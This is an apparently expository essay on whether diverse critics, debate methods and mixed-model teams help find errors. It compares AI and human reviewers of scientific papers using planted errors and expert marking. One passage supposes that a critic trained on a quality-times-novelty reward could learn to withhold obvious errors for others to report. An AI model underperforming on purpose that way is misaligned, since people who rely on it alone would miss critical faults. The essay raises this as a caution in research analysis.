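For a group that averages numerical estimates, Krogh and Vedelsby showed exactly how much difference helps in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995):

squared error of the group's average = members' average squared error − members' spread around the group's average.

Suppose that the true value is 10 and three members estimate 8, 9 and 12. The group's average is 9.667.

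| Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2.778 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.444 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.444 |
| Average | 3 | 2.889 |

The group's squared error is 3 − 2.889 = 0.111, far below its best member's, because the high estimate cancels most of the error in the two low ones. Spread can't be negative, so the group's squared error can never exceed the average of its members' squared errors.

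But more spread makes the group more accurate only when the spread rises by more than the members' average error. If the member who said 8 says 5 instead, the spread rises from 2.889 to 8.222, but the members' average error rises from 3 to 10, so the group's error rises from 0.111 to 1.778.

The identity applies to critics that give a number, such as a grade for a proof or the probability that a diagnosis is wrong, but not directly to votes or lists of objections.

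### Rewarding difference in training

Liu and Yao turned this idea into a training method in *Ensemble Learning via Negative Correlation* (1999). They trained several neural networks together and added a penalty to each network's loss, the number that training tries to reduce. If network *i* gives the estimate *F*ᵢ, the true value is *d* and the group's average is *F̄*, then

loss = ½ × (*F*ᵢ − *d*)² + λ × (*F*ᵢ − *F̄*) × (sum of the other networks' distances from *F̄*).

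The last term is negative when a network is on the opposite side of the average from the others, so disagreeing with them lowers its loss. The setting λ, from 0 to 1, controls how much this counts. If we hold the average fixed, training pushes an estimate down when the following quantity is positive and up when it is negative:

(1 − λ) × (*F*ᵢ − *d*) + λ × (*F̄* − *d*).

For the member whose estimate is 12, this is 2 when λ is 0, so training pulls the estimate down towards the true value of 10. At λ = 0.5 the pull weakens to 0.83. At λ = 1 it is −0.33, so training pushes the estimate further above the true value because the group's average is too low. A network trained at λ = 1 is therefore useful as part of its group but may be inaccurate by itself.

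Language models write text instead of numbers, so a penalty for them needs another way to measure difference. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to decide whether two responses to the same prompt have essentially the same content. A response's novelty is the share of the other responses that differ from it, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its novelty. This gave better and more varied results than training for quality alone in creative writing and competition maths.

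Multiplying the two scores would matter a great deal for a critic, because the easiest way to be original is to invent a fault. Suppose there are five critiques of one proof, and each gets 1 for quality if the fault it reports is real and 0 if it is imaginary.

| Critique | Novelty | Quality × novelty | Quality + novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three critiques name the same division by zero | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 1.5 each |
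| One names a real gap in another step | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One names an imaginary fault | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As in DeepSeek's training, multiplying the scores gives no reward for the imaginary fault. But it also halves the reward for naming the division by zero, which may be the error that invalidates the proof. A critic trained this way could learn to leave obvious errors for others to report, which would be dangerous if someone then used it alone.

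Nobody appears to have trained error-finding critics with either kind of diversity reward. OpenAI and DeepSeek, for example, rewarded each critique on its own merits and gave no credit for finding something that other critiques had missed. So we don't know whether such training would raise a panel's recall or mostly add false alarms.

### Passing on the answers that disagree

An approach that needs fewer resources leaves the models as they are and changes what they read. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) gives an example of the problem this approach is meant to solve. Several models correctly linked the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" to West Virginia, but they confused that state with Virginia and all gave the same wrong answer. In a discussion, each model would have seen the same answer from the others.

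Estornell and Liu make three changes before each new round of discussion:

1. Quality pruning keeps the half of the earlier responses that are closest in meaning to the question.
2. Diversity pruning keeps a smaller set of these, chosen to be as far apart in meaning as possible.
3. Misconception refutation has a model list the errors in each remaining response and correct them with as few changes as possible.

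To measure closeness, they convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then had six copies of a model debate for ten rounds, with and without the changes. These are the average results across four older models and four sets of questions:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 53.8% |
| Ordinary debate | 58.9% |
| Debate with diversity pruning only | 56.2% |
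| Debate with quality pruning only | 57.3% |
| Debate with misconception refutation only | 60.9% |
| Debate with all three | 62.5% |

Diversity pruning alone did worse than ordinary debate in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Only refutation, a form of criticism, helped by itself. Estornell and Liu designed the three changes to work together, and the full set beat refutation alone, but the experiment can't show whether diversity pruning contributed to that improvement. The experiment also didn't include a plain vote for comparison.

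Diversity pruning provably makes a wrong outcome less likely when at least half of the models share a misconception. But when most of the models are right, it removes support for the right answer, so deciding whether to prune requires knowing which case applies.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, select answers only once, before the discussion starts. They sample ten answers from a model and begin with five that include as many different answers as possible. With this selection, at least one starting answer was right on 91% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 79%, and on 90% for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 74%.

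The method can reduce the right answer's share. Suppose seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. The five selected answers will be the three wrong ones and two right ones, so the right answer's share falls from 70% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues prove that a diverse start helps, but their proof assumes that more distinct answers never make success less likely. This case casts doubt on that assumption.

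Their other change is to have each model state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They train the models to give high numbers when they are right and low ones when they are wrong, and to use the others' numbers when revising. If right answers come with higher confidence on average, they carry more weight, and discussion can then raise the expected accuracy instead of leaving it level. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of questions:

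| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from diverse answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Diverse starting answers raised accuracy by about one point over a plain vote, but on a broad set of exam questions they lowered it by more than two points for both models. Trained confidence helped more. Once the models had it, adding diverse starting answers raised accuracy by half a point for one model and not at all for the other.

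Even these small gains overstate the benefit of the new methods, because the vote used five answers, while a debate from diverse answers used about 30. The confidence training also drew on four of the six question sets, while the vote came from untrained models. Training does not explain the whole gain, because models trained to combine diverse answers without the confidence reward reached only 74.0% and 70.0%. In ordinary debates, the variety of the starting answers had almost no correlation with how much the debate helped (0.07 and 0.02).

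The third selection method filters messages during the discussion. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an extra model call after each round takes in all the answers and the result of the latest vote. It returns the ID numbers of the messages that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and the system passes those messages on unchanged. If two agents say 117 and one correctly says 124, the two who are wrong can read the dissenting argument without also reading each other's support for 117. Each agent also sees how uncertain the others were and which answer won the vote.

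| Model | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Debate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

The filtered debate beat the vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points on average over six tasks. This is the best result for any of the selection methods, but several details weaken it. The researchers reported the better of two rounds, which a user could not identify without an answer key, and the debate produced more answers than the vote. The largest gain also came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose filter removed the fewest messages. It passed on an average of 3.7 or 3.8 of the four messages in the two tasks where the researchers counted them.

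The vote was also an unstable baseline. The researchers reran it when testing teams in which each agent reads only some of the other agents' responses. That restriction doesn't affect a vote without discussion, yet Qwen2.5-1.5B's voting score on school maths was 49.4% in one set of results and 60.4% in the other.

On arithmetic and logic problems, the filter raised the accuracy of the two smallest models by an average of 12.9 points over ordinary debate. A filter told to keep the most similar answers raised it by 9.1 points, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing messages that disagree.

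### Teams of different models

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, built teams of ten agents, five from each of two small models. In one condition the agents read one another's answers for two rounds after their first attempt. In the other, each agent reconsidered its own answer without seeing anyone else's. A vote settled the final answer in both. The table compares each mixed team with the better of the two teams made from only one of its models:

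| Mixed team | Questions | Discussion: mixed | Discussion: best single-model team | Self-correction: mixed | Self-correction: best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | Maths | 33.7% | 58.8% | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen and Llama | Exams | 48.3% | 60.7% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama and Ministral | Maths | 62.0% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama and Ministral | Exams | 48.0% | 62.0% | 54.5% | 65.3% |

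The mixed team did worse in six of the eight comparisons. One simple explanation is that half of each mixed team came from a model that was worse at the task, and those agents had as many votes as the better ones. Discussion does not seem to be the cause, because the mixed teams fell short by about as much in the four comparisons without it.

That explanation fits the exam questions but not the maths result, where the mixed Qwen and Llama team scored lower than a team of either model alone. Before any discussion, the share of maths problems that at least one of the ten agents got right was 19.3% for the mixed team, 39.7% for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3% for ten copies of Llama. Mixing can't have caused this gap, because every agent was still working alone. The mixed team may have had harder problems, or something may have gone wrong in the run. *The Cost of Consensus* used only one run of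 100 questions per task, so it is weak evidence against mixed teams and, despite the 22.7-point gain in one comparison, no stronger evidence for them.

A much larger experiment separates the value of mixing models from the value of having them talk. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small open models, 19 of which they combined in mixed teams. A team of three models that debates for three rounds produces nine answers. They compared each team with a plain vote over nine independent answers from the same three models, so both methods generated the same number of answers. Other teams had two or four different models, with one of them used twice:

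| Team | Number of teams | Debate | Vote | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 80 | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.0 |
| Two models, stronger one used twice | 15 | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.7 |
| Two models, weaker one used twice | 15 | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.6 |
| Four models, strongest one used twice | 20 | 91.9% | 91.8% | 0.0 |
| Four models, weakest one used twice | 20 | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.6 |

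Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The deficit for teams of three recurred on a second set of problems. Debate therefore gave mixed teams no overall advantage over a vote. In the experiment's comparison of single-model teams, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens.

Mixing models did help in other ways. During discussion, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams. In 19 combinations of team and task, a mixed team of weak or middling models beat its own best member by at least ten points. But in those cases a vote among the same models gained even more, averaging 16.4 points compared with 13.5 for debate. Mixing helped there because the models made different mistakes, and voting was enough to benefit from this without any discussion.

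Team members' skill mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. Mixed teams scored in between, and those with more skilled members scored higher. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that most mixed teams scored between the best and worst single-model teams.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that could have distorted earlier comparisons. A debate transcript grows with every round, and for five models it filled the space available for text. Those models then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Before the researchers fixed this, debate among copies of the same model seemed to score 1.8 points lower than an equally large vote. Afterwards the two were level. Researchers who don't check for empty answers may therefore conclude that debate performs worse when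 the models have only run out of space.

These results depend on how the team settles on an answer, because a judge who chooses one answer can ignore weak members that would outvote a strong one. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that, with a judge choosing, a team of Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Claude Haiku had a win rate of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for an all-strong team that cost 2.5 times as much. The proposed explanation is that a weak answer makes the best one stand out. That is possible, but the comparison was exploratory, and Haiku replaced a strong model, so the gain could have come from adding Haiku or from removing the other model.

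### Assigning the role of dissenter

The simplest way to make critics differ is to instruct one agent to object. People who face an appointed devil's advocate think less about the other side than people who face a sincere dissenter. This need not be true of language models, which may respond to the argument without considering who believes it.

In *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025), Wang, Yan and colleagues describe "silent agreement", in which a team of medical AI agents settles on a diagnosis without examining it. They add an agent that challenges the emerging consensus, called the "Catfish Agent" after the idea that a catfish keeps the other fish in a tank active. It intervenes more strongly in difficult cases and adjusts its tone so that the other agents engage with the criticism. The system beat single models and other teams of agents on twelve sets of medical questions, three of which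 included images.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third watches the cost and a fourth checks the panel's work for mistakes. The fifth, Dr. Challenger, is a devil's advocate who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could rule it out. This role is more specific than a general instruction to disagree, because a test result can settle the objection.

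Neither system's main result shows how much the dissenter contributes. The Catfish comparison is between complete systems. In Microsoft's first test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 diagnosed about 79% of cases correctly by itself and about 80% as the five-doctor panel, while the panel spent about 70% less on tests. The saving probably came more from the doctor who watches the cost than from the one who objects, but the result can't confirm this because it measures all five roles together.

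An assigned dissenter may help only because the system takes another turn on the problem. A fair test would replace the dissenter with an ordinary member, keep the number of model calls the same, and count both the errors corrected and the correct answers changed to wrong ones.

Roles can also have a cost of their own. Ferreira and colleagues gave agents unusual personalities, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each of the 23 models, they chose one team of three whose personalities were nearly identical and another whose personalities were as different as possible. Both teams did worse than agents with no assigned personality:

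| Team | School maths | General knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned personalities | 91.2% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| Nearly identical personalities (change in points) | −4.3 | −4.2 | −7.3 |
| Most different personalities (change in points) | −2.7 | −1.3 | −4.4 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that playing any role lowers a small model's accuracy, and that varying the roles recovers part of the loss. The length of the instructions explained little of the loss. The loss was smaller in more capable models, and Llama-4-Scout, the largest, did better with varied personalities than with a plain vote on two tasks. These roles were deliberately odd and none of the teams had a designated critic, so a relevant role such as Dr. Challenger's could work better. The experiment still shows that developers should compare a role with no role, not only with other roles.

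### How discussion removes variety

Variety created at the start of a discussion may not last. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. On the maths problems, this lowered the share of copies giving the most common answer in the first round from 58.4% to 49.5%. After the discussion, the share was 83.5% at the lower temperature and 82.5% at the higher one, so nearly all the extra variety had disappeared. Accuracy was only half a point higher at the higher temperature.

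Discussion also removed right answers. Before discussion, at least one agent in the mixed team of Qwen and Llama had the right answer to the exam questions 74.7% of the time. This fell to 65.0% after discussion, but rose to 81.3% when the agents reconsidered their own answers alone. For the team of Llama and Ministral, it fell from 73.5% to 65.5% with discussion and rose to 85.0% when the agents worked alone. A reviewer who reads all the answers would therefore be more likely to find a right one among them if the agents had not discussed the questions.

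In teams made from one model, Bertalanič and Fortuna also replaced the other agents' messages with reasoning about unrelated problems. In five of the six combinations of model and task, teams were more accurate when agents read this unrelated reasoning than when they read real arguments. Some of the differences were small, and the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful methods. Still, the result is some evidence against the value of discussion, since real arguments usually helped no more than irrelevant text.

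The same narrowing occurs in tasks with no single right answer. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran each method 15 times on prompts for essays, scientific ideas and other creative work. It measured variety on a scale from 1 (all 15 results identical) to 15 (all completely different). Ordinary debate improved quality by 2.8 to 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, but it lowered variety in all eight combinations of model and task. The largest fall was only from 2.69 to 2.44, and several were within the run-to-run variation.

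They could prevent this fall in variety by giving each agent a different way of thinking, such as logical, emotional or analogical, reminding it of this every round, and showing it only the two responses least like its own. In the case where variety had fallen most, it rose to 3.51 instead, and quality stayed about the same as in ordinary debate.

This is the clearest success among the methods that try to preserve difference, and it came from assigned roles, which had lowered accuracy on factual questions. The results differ because an unusual story can be as good as a typical one, while an unusual answer to a maths problem is usually wrong. Finding errors resembles both tasks. Variety helps critics think of ways a conclusion might fail, but it may not help them judge which objections are true. A sensible design would keep critics apart while they look for faults and use a separate check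 to decide which faults are real, though these experiments didn't test this design on critics.

### When difference adds only noise

Giving agents different instructions or settings doesn't necessarily lead them to make different mistakes. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, agents in teams with more varied personalities disagreed in their first answers no more often than agents in teams with nearly identical personalities. Giving the agents different temperatures also had no measurable effect on the accuracy of a vote.

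A critic can make mistakes independently of another critic and still add nothing. In the earlier example, a critic catches 60 of the 100 errors in 1,000 conclusions and raises 90 false alarms. It passes the other 850 conclusions, 40 of them wrong. Suppose a second critic objects to 20% of all conclusions at random. Its mistakes are uncorrelated with the first critic's, so it is an ideal partner by that measure, but its objections are no more likely to fall on wrong conclusions than on correct ones.

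Among the 850 conclusions that the first critic passed, the random critic objects to eight wrong ones and 162 sound ones. Recall rises from 60% to 68%, but only 4.7% of the new objections are right. Wrong conclusions make up the same share of the 850, so a person would do just as well by picking 170 of the 850 at random.

Developers can test whether a new critic is worth adding by taking the conclusions that the existing critics passed and measuring what share of the ones it objects to are wrong. If that share is no higher than among all the conclusions the others passed, the new critic is adding noise. If it is much higher, the new critic is finding errors that the others miss, even if it comes from the same company or often agrees with them. The test needs enough known errors that a few lucky finds don't decide the result.

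## How many errors people and AI reviewers catch

Most comparisons of human and AI reviewers use scientific papers that people wrote. In some studies, experts judge whether each criticism is correct, which shows how often each reviewer is right but not how many errors it misses. In others, researchers plant errors and count how many each reviewer finds. The recent planted-error tests of AI paper reviewers didn't include human reviewers, so they can't show whether people would have found more. OpenAI did compare CriticGPT with paid programmers, but on short pieces of code.

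### Scientists mark each criticism

Human reviewers often disagree about whether to accept a paper, so comparing reviewers by their verdicts would reveal little. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026) therefore compares individual criticisms.

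The researchers chose 82 papers that *Nature* and its sister journals had published along with the human reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro then reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review. Each model could open the supplementary files and code, search the web (except the publisher's site) and make up to five criticisms.

Next, 45 scientists spent 469 hours marking 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. They decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated how much it mattered, from 0 to 2, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. A criticism earned full marks if it was correct, highly significant and well supported:

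| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human on full marks was statistically significant, while the other two models were about level with that human. But about 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% of the top-rated human's.

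The share of criticisms with full marks is a strict form of precision, and limiting the models to five criticisms probably helped them. A reviewer with that limit will leave out minor criticisms, whereas the human reviewers made about nine criticisms on average. The researchers, however, consider the limit a stricter test for the models. The top-rated humans still supplied more useful criticism in total, earning full marks 544 times compared with 259 for GPT-5.2.

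The AI reviews also had a fixed format of claims with supporting quotations. The scientists could probably recognise this format, and the required quotations may have raised the AI reviews' marks for evidence.

A second scientist judged the criticisms of 27 papers. The two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but they would often have agreed by chance because most criticisms were correct. The agreement statistics imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only just over a third of the time. The averages in the table are more reliable than any single judgement because they combine many, but experts often disagree about what counts as a false alarm.

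### New criticisms and repeated ones

To find out whether the reviewers noticed the same problems, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of criticisms. Two criticisms matched if they made the same objection to the same part of the paper. The match rate was 21% for criticisms from two different AI reviewers, 5% for a person and an AI, and 3% for two people.

About 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in the human reviews. Of these, the scientists judged 82% correct and gave 48% full marks, so about one in eight of all the AI criticisms was both new and fully useful.

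A single AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as a second human reviewer (26%). Together, the three AI reviewers made 46% of the human reviewer's criticisms and 59% of those given full marks, so replacing the human reviewers with them would have lost about four in ten of the best human criticisms. When the models missed a criticism, they had usually commented on the same part of the paper but objected to something else about it.

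The researchers also built an automatic version of the test, in which a model marks the criticisms. When GPT-5.4 could make up to five criticisms per paper, it found 27% of the human criticisms that had earned full marks. With a limit of 15, it found 42%, and its precision did not fall. Part of an AI reviewer's low recall may therefore come from the instruction to be brief. However, the marking model scores at least some reviewers too highly. It gave full marks to 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists gave full marks to 60%.

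### Where AI reviewers go wrong

The scientists' written comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. That was true, but the scientist who assessed the criticism explained that CERN keeps this information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. Another 46 comments concerned demands that were too harsh or outside a paper's scope.

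In 37 comments, the scientists said that an AI reviewer had reported something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation and several lines of explanation for that correction. The researchers blame the models' limited memory. A model that has to read a long paper, its supplements and its code will summarise the earlier material when it runs out of space, and the summary can leave out the relevant passage.

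Anyone can refute a false claim that something is missing from a manuscript by searching the text, but only someone who knows the field's norms can dismiss a reviewer's demand as unreasonable.

The scientists also praised the AI reviewers for laborious work that people tend to skip, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading source code. When reviewing a quantum physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared a formula in the text with the published algorithm and code, and found that readers couldn't tell which version the authors had used. None of the paper's other reviewers had checked this, and the scientist who marked the criticism admitted that they don't usually read the code because it takes too long.

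### Planted errors

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (June 2026), Nguyen and colleagues measured recall by planting four kinds of errors: altered formulas, false claims, faulty reasoning, and flaws in the design or analysis of experiments. The best system, the open-source program OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors.

OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time. It checks each passage against the neighbouring ones and against a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations and claims, and merges duplicate comments at the end. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a single prompt asking for all the errors in the paper. They also tested 'coarse, a program in which several agents review different sections and an editing step then removes some of their comments:

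| Model | Single prompt | OpenAIReview | 'coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% | 20.7% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31.4% | 45.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% | 12.3% |

OpenAIReview found more errors than a single prompt did with every model, while coarse found fewer. More agents therefore don't guarantee better recall, and an editing step meant to remove false alarms can also remove correct objections.

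OpenAIReview improved most over the single prompt on errors in the prose. It caught 68.4% of the faulty reasoning, compared with 36.8% for the single prompt. The gain was smaller for altered formulas, probably because a reviewer can often spot a wrong formula by looking at it, whereas a faulty argument may conflict only with something several pages earlier, which the summary preserves. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so these figures may understate what they can do.

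Nguyen and colleagues also had the systems review real conference papers without planted errors. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments on poorly regarded papers and 16 on highly regarded ones. The number of comments gives some indication of a paper's quality, but even a very good paper will receive many.

### False alarms on unaltered papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues measured recall and false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). They took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and made three altered copies of each. Each altered copy contained up to four errors: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in what the paper claims about a cited work, and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant. The reviewers also read an unaltered copy of every paper.

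Some of the reviewers were general-purpose models. They received either one sentence asking for a referee report or detailed instructions 978 lines long. Claude Code, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, could also run programs and download papers. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, used models from three companies and had separate parts for checking mathematics, numbers and citations. The table gives the share of planted errors that each reviewer found:

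| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | – | 70.6% | – | 76.7% |

With the one-sentence request, the best and worst models differed by about 50 percentage points. Two small models that other developers had trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% of the errors.

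Having tools helped only when the instructions led the model to use them. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code wrote 21 programs to check calculations when given detailed instructions, and none when given a one-sentence instruction. It never opened a cited paper either way, though it could have. Skepthical must open cited papers, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned enough of the literature to recognise many of the false claims.

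The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. The subtle errors included typos, which a good reviewer might not mention.

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues examined the systems' objections to the unaltered copies. Because these copies could also contain real mistakes, panels of models and automatic checks sorted the objections into real issues, false alarms and unclear cases. Apart from the two small models, every system's share of clear false alarms was below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three general-purpose models with detailed instructions.

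Mathematical objections were much less reliable than the rest. Across the leading systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. Someone with limited time should therefore check a mathematical objection before acting on it, but can initially put more trust in a report that two sections contradict each other.

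False alarms can make up a larger share of objections even when their number falls. The detailed instructions cut GPT-5.5's false alarms in machine learning from 12 to 9, but they also cut its total objections from 131 to 69, so their share rose from 9% to 13%. A person checking every objection would have had less work, despite the lower precision.

These false-alarm figures are probably too low, because they exclude unclear cases and objections too vague to check. The researchers also used Skepthical's mathematics module to judge everyone's mathematical objections, which may have favoured Skepthical. AI judges decided which planted errors each review had found, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.

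### How the wording of the request changes the result

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested a much smaller change in wording. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 machine-learning papers containing 145 planted errors. Alharbi had confirmed that each error contradicted something else in the paper, so a careful reader could find it. One prompt only asked for a review. The other added a sentence telling the model to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, and the descriptions of figures against the figures.

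The added sentence required almost no extra resources and raised recall from 12.1% to 22.2%, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. The audit doesn't report how many false alarms the new wording caused, so the effect on precision is unknown.

Alharbi's results also suggest that the models were often not checking at all. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a *p*-value of 0.08, which a reader can recognise from the sentence alone. Neither model found any of the statements that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Giving the models the figures lowered recall. When they had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not received.

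The models were also poor judges of overall quality. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models' averages for every group of papers were between 7.0 and 8.1. These models are well behind current ones, so their recall is weak evidence of what AI reviewers can do now. But the performance of the newer models that Zubeldia and colleagues tested also depended heavily on their instructions, so anyone who just asks for a review may get a much weaker one than the model could write.

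### What authors and other reviewers thought

The largest trial in real use took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system using an OpenAI model wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, in addition to the human reviews. The AI gave no scores and did not recommend acceptance or rejection.

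The system examined a paper in five stages, from how well the paper presents its case to whether its results matter, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It caught 63.9% of 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. The final draft sometimes left out errors that an earlier stage had found. For example, the significance stage caught 53% of significance errors, but the finished review caught only 45%.

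Authors and conference reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. They rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap on identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). They also thought the AI reviews emphasized minor issues more, made more technical errors and gave more unhelpful suggestions.

Among the conference's reviewers and organisers, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

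The survey measures opinions, not errors found. People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from an AI. Authors also favoured the AI reviews more than the conference's reviewers did, perhaps partly because those reviews gave no score and so couldn't directly lower a paper's chances.

Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, avoided some of these problems by hiding where each report came from. They took 44 meta-analyses in economics and asked the researchers who wrote each one to rank three AI reports on it by how useful they were for improving the paper. A leading model had written one report in a single pass, and two multi-agent debate tools had written the others. Havranek and Irsova had built both tools and expected them to win.

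The authors preferred the single-pass report, ranking it on average 0.66 and 0.57 places above the reports from the two debate tools, even though one of those tools used about thirty times as many tokens. An AI judge from the Gemini family, which had written none of the reports, would have ranked that tool first. A developer relying on this judge would have chosen a much more expensive system that authors found less useful.

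Authors and AI judges disagreed even more about human reviews. Authors who remembered their paper's journal review usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's review last. The authors may have remembered the review fondly because it preceded publication, and they were judging usefulness, not correctness. Still, the result is a reason to distrust comparisons that use AI judges to decide whether AI or human reviews are better.

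### Questions without a checkable answer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied judgments that can't be checked against a planted error or a known result. It tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, is better. The right answer was whichever proposal experienced researchers preferred.

Even experts often disagree about such proposals. When researchers scored them separately, they agreed on which of two was better only an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Baig and colleagues then had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Keeping only preferences held with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to 77% and left 92 pairs.

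The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of these pairs, give or take about ten percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Most of the other models did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but there is little sign in the results that the models' progress in other areas has improved this kind of judgement.

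The human figure is also uncertain. For most pairs, Baig and colleagues estimated it by comparing scores for the two proposals that could come from different researchers. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the experts could sometimes have been right.

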